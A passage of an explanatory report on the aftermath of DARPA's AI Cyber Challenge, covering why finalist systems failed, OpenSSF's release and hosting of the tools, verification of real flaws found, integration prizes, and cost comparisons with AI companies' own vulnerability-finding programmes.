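Zhang and colleagues conclude that system stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits was competitive until the third phase and Theori until the fourth, after which their scores barely rose. Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic that needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, probably triggered both stalls. Lacrosse's central scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered.

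Smaller faults also hurt teams' results. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for proofs than any team except Team Atlanta, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches, and it finished sixth. Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly. Even Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, though it kept scoring through all seven phases. Team Atlanta said balancing innovation and stability was its greatest challenge.

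The order of the challenges magnified the effect. Many of the flaws in the later phases were easy to find because the organisers had intended them to test patching and the recognition of duplicates. A system that was still running could score on these without unusual skill at finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reliable use of the simpler tools they tested would have earned a place in the top three.

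Teams sent the organisers only selected records of what their systems were doing, so the study's explanations for several failures are educated guesses. About half the study's authors also belong to Team Atlanta, the winner, which could have biased it. But its main conclusion does little to favour the team, since it attributes much of the lead to breakdowns in other teams' systems, and the scores over time come from the organisers' database.

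The ranking is therefore good evidence of which systems worked for six days without help, but not of which had the best methods. A high score shows that a team's approach worked, but a low score may result from a technical fault such as a full disk. Reliability matters to users, but poor reliability is easier to fix afterwards than a weak method. A project choosing among the systems would do better to test several on its own code than to pick the winner.

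## OpenSSF, the release of the tools and the repair of real flaws, to 2026

DARPA's rules required the finalists to publish their systems, and since the final, OpenSSF has worked on making them usable so that software projects can test them on their own code. OpenSSF also arranged for experts to check the real flaws that the systems had found.

### From adviser to host

In August 2023 the Linux Foundation announced that OpenSSF would "guide teams" in building their systems. In practice OpenSSF advised only the organisers. Jeff Diecks, who leads its work on the contest, said on its podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that it had kept away from the teams to protect the integrity of the competition. After the final it had to introduce itself to each team.

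OpenSSF's main contribution during the contest was a monthly meeting where the planners could hear from maintainers, the people who run open-source projects. OpenSSF credits these meetings with helping to shape a contest that valued patching flaws as well as finding them. Diecks says OpenSSF also consistently urged the organisers for two years not to reward systems that make maintainers' lives harder. The final's scoring only partly reflects that advice, since it favoured patches over proofs but was lenient towards inaccurate submissions.

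After the final, OpenSSF set up a special interest group on cyber reasoning systems, which meets every two weeks. The contest rules had forbidden teams to share their technical approaches, but in the group they show each other the flaws they have found and discuss how maintainers reacted. OpenSSF also hosts two projects that came out of the contest: OSS-CRS, a framework for running the systems, and FuzzingBrain, the system of the fourth-placed team. It has accepted a third project, according to Woeste.

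### The duty to publish

To accept a semifinal or final prize, a team had to agree to publish both its semifinal and final systems no later than two weeks after the final. It had to release all the code and other material it had produced for its entry, including any models, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. If a team missed the deadline, DARPA could publish the system for it, because finalists had to hand over everything needed to build and run their systems.

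The rules exempted intellectual property that existed before the contest began in March 2024, so a firm could use its older tools without releasing them. They also exempted outside commercial products on which a system relied, including the commercial language models that did most of the AI work in the final. Anyone can download the finalists' code for free, but running it as the teams did requires paying an AI company to use its models.

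Zellic, VERSATIL and PANACEA each won only the $1 million small-business prize, which did not require them to release their work. Together, the three firms received $3 million of the $29.5 million in prize money.

Four of the seven finalists' systems were public on 8 August 2025, when DARPA announced the results. A fifth followed, and eventually all seven were public. It is unclear whether the last ones met the two-week deadline.

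### Why the code was hard to reuse

The finalists built their systems for large, well-funded Azure clusters, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a lone developer or a small project needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. Diecks (2026) writes in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that many of the systems also depended on the contest's own infrastructure, which made them hard to reuse or extend.

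The systems' output was also a problem because they had been built to feed results to a scoring program. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had to change the systems so that they wrote reports people could easily read and handled a wider range of inputs.

Trail of Bits dealt with this for its own system, Buttercup. Within about a month it had a version that could run on a developer's laptop. Team Atlanta led work on a more general solution, OSS-CRS, which OpenSSF took in on 2 April 2026. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a platform that finds no flaws itself but runs other systems that do. The user writes one configuration file, and the platform then works in three phases:

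1. It prepares the chosen systems.
2. It builds the program that they will examine.
3. It runs the systems on that program.

Each system runs in its own isolated software container, with a fixed share of processor time, memory and spending on AI models. The systems cannot contact each other directly, but the platform can pass test inputs, proofs, patches and suspected flaws between them. One system can therefore repair a flaw that another has found. Such sharing could be valuable, because the finalists together found many more planted vulnerabilities than any one of them alone.

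OSS-CRS removes the need for a cloud cluster, but it works with programs in the OSS-Fuzz format, so a project that has never set up fuzzing must do that first. Team Atlanta also intends to add a benchmark for comparing systems. The final's ranking could not show which techniques work, and Zhang and colleagues consider tests on a single platform the most accurate way to find out.

### Checking the real flaws

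The systems found real vulnerabilities in the final, and someone had to report them. Maintainers already receive many poor reports, and the organisers did not want to add to them. OpenSSF therefore brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which works on open-source security. OSTIF chose Ada Logics for the work, a team with long experience of fuzzing and reporting flaws.

Ada Logics reproduced each bug before anyone reported it, with help from the finalists and Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest with DARPA. They then privately sent maintainers the proof, advice on a repair and, in several cases, a patch that one of the systems had written. They kept the details secret until the project released a fix or the standard 90-day period ended.

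There are three published counts of these finds:

| Source | Count | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's count of August 2025, given by OpenSSF | 18 | Real vulnerabilities found in the final |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | Distinct vulnerabilities in ten projects |
| Woeste | 27 | Issues that Ada Logics reproduced |

None of the three sources explains the differences. The figure of 18 was probably a first count, since it came out within days of the final, while Zhang and colleagues worked later from the organisers' full database. The gap between 25 and 27 may come from grouping, since two crashes with the same cause could be counted as two issues but only one vulnerability.

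These figures do not show how many finds the projects accepted as security flaws, and Woeste writes only that some did not qualify. Apache POI, for instance, warns users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so it does not treat an unexpected exception as a security problem. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the other bugs, but the project had not yet fixed it.

Some projects had repaired their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this happened because the teams had already given those projects new harnesses, which exposed the same bugs. If so, the contest contributed to these repairs too. Woeste also suggests that future systems should check a project's documentation to see what it counts as a security flaw before reporting a bug.

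One of the affected programs was healthcare-data-harmonization, so the systems found at least one bug in the final's medical software. Woeste does not say how serious it was.

Zhang and colleagues counted 25 real vulnerabilities. The systems patched 12 of these, or 48%, compared with 80% of the planted ones the systems found. The number of real flaws is small, but the gap suggests that results on planted flaws overstate how well the systems repair real ones.

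### The integration prizes

In August 2025, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software outside the contest. Each of the seven teams could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and monitored how they dealt with maintainers. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage program Redis. DARPA had awarded $830,000, or 59% of the money.

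That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. If the limit applied to each project, a team that found several flaws in one program should have received no more than $10,000 for all of them. The total would still be possible if several teams had each won the full amount for the same programs, but a limit of $10,000 per vulnerability fits the figures better.

Woeste gives the contest's total prize money as $30.5 million. The prizes on offer came to $30.9 million, including the integration prizes, and DARPA paid out $30.33 million if it awarded the main prizes in full. Woeste's number is closer to the payout figure and may be a loose rounding of it.

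### What the teams found next

Three finalists have published totals for their work on real software since the contest:

| Team | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Of these, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | not given | not given | not given |

These add up to 109, more than the 83 that DARPA counted for all seven teams, probably because the teams included finds that fell outside the prize scheme.

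FuzzingBrain gives the most detail, covering October 2025 to February 2026. It rated 22 of the flaws it found as critical or high severity. One was in simdutf, a text-conversion library used by Node.js, which runs many web services. The maintainers responded promptly and released a fix. The developers of Apache Avro, a data format, and CUPS, a printing system, also made repairs within days. The developers of BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, had not yet fixed any of the five flaws reported to them.

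The team puts its false-alarm rate below 5%, which is hard to verify because maintainers had yet to confirm 19 of the 62 reports. The team also chose projects that welcome outside reports, so other projects might respond less readily.

The teams also learned that some maintainers found it too aggressive when a stranger's first contact was a finished patch in their review queue. The special interest group suggested opening a discussion first, explaining what the system had found and how, and attaching the patch. 42-b3yond-6ug, which has concentrated on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), arranged to get advice from a kernel maintainer.

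### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Maintainers have good reason to be cautious about these patches. The OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong, even though they had passed every automatic check. Diecks calls such failures dangerous because only a human reviewer can catch them.

The top systems in the final did at most slightly better than the lower end of that range. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, one patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another fixed a crash in a system program but introduced a memory leak. A project's own tests often miss such errors because nobody wrote a test for that behaviour.

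OSS-CRS can reduce the problem by collecting patches from several systems and choosing the one most likely to be correct. In the team's research, this consistently matched or beat the best single system. It cannot help when every patch is wrong, so OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to have people check both reports and patches before they reach the maintainers.

Such checking is slow. Zhang and colleagues needed about one person-week to review 53 patches by Claude Code that had passed the automatic checks.

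### The AI companies' own programmes

By 2026 the companies that had supplied the contest's models were themselves looking for flaws on a much larger scale. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because it could find serious vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which the company's system found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. By comparison, the contest team 42-b3yond-6ug had reported 12 flaws in the kernel and related components.

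OpenAI's run cost $1.2 million in model use. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. Excluding those, the cost was about $1,900 per flaw.

Several finalists maintain that their tools are much cheaper than those of the AI companies. Trent Brunson, director of research and development at Trail of Bits, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company using Claude might spend $50,000 to $75,000 without realising it and get little useful information. He made the comparison before OpenAI published its kernel results. The available figures give it little support:

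| Work | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| Theori's system in the final | about $1,600 per accepted patch | All computing and model use, including finding flaws |
| OpenAI's kernel run | about $1,280 per flaw | Model use for finding, checking and patching |
| Claude Code, in tests by Zhang and colleagues | about $3.60 per flaw correctly patched | Model use for patching only |
| Team Atlanta's simple patching agent, in the same tests | about $7.20 per flaw correctly patched | Model use for patching only |

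Theori spent the least per patch of any finalist, yet its cost was about the same as OpenAI's. The comparison is rough, because Theori's figure includes cloud computing and OpenAI's may not. OpenAI also had a harder target in the Linux kernel, which experts have examined for decades, whereas many of the final's flaws were easy to find.

The last two rows allow a fairer comparison because both tools received the same 63 flaws with working proofs. Claude Code correctly patched two more flaws than the agent from Team Atlanta, the winning team, and cost about half as much. But that agent was only one component of Team Atlanta's system, and the test did not cover finding flaws, which is more expensive.

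There is still a plausible case for the finalists' tools. Trail of Bits designed Buttercup to break the work into small steps that mid-priced models can handle, and to use conventional software wherever that is enough. OSS-CRS lets users cap spending on models. Carney told OpenSSF that the finalists' computing costs were only tens to hundreds of dollars per flaw found or patch produced. But the systems mostly call Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so a fall in those companies' prices would make both kinds of tool cheaper. Nobody has published a test comparing a complete contest system with the newest models on the same code.

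The finalists also have a commercial interest in the comparison. Theori sells Xint, its vulnerability-finding system, to businesses. Trail of Bits has chosen not to sell Buttercup, but it does security work for clients and is a partner in one of OpenAI's programmes. OpenAI has an interest in showing what its models can do.

For many maintainers, the time it takes to deal with reports may now matter more than the cost of finding flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that AI has driven the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000. One person working at the pace of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers would need about 18 weeks to check 948 patches, and probably longer if they were for kernel code.

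OpenAI has adopted a safeguard much like the one OpenSSF adopted after the final. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers from Trail of Bits review every security issue by hand before it goes to a maintainer. They reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates and check each finding against the project's documentation. Maintainers decide which patches to use.
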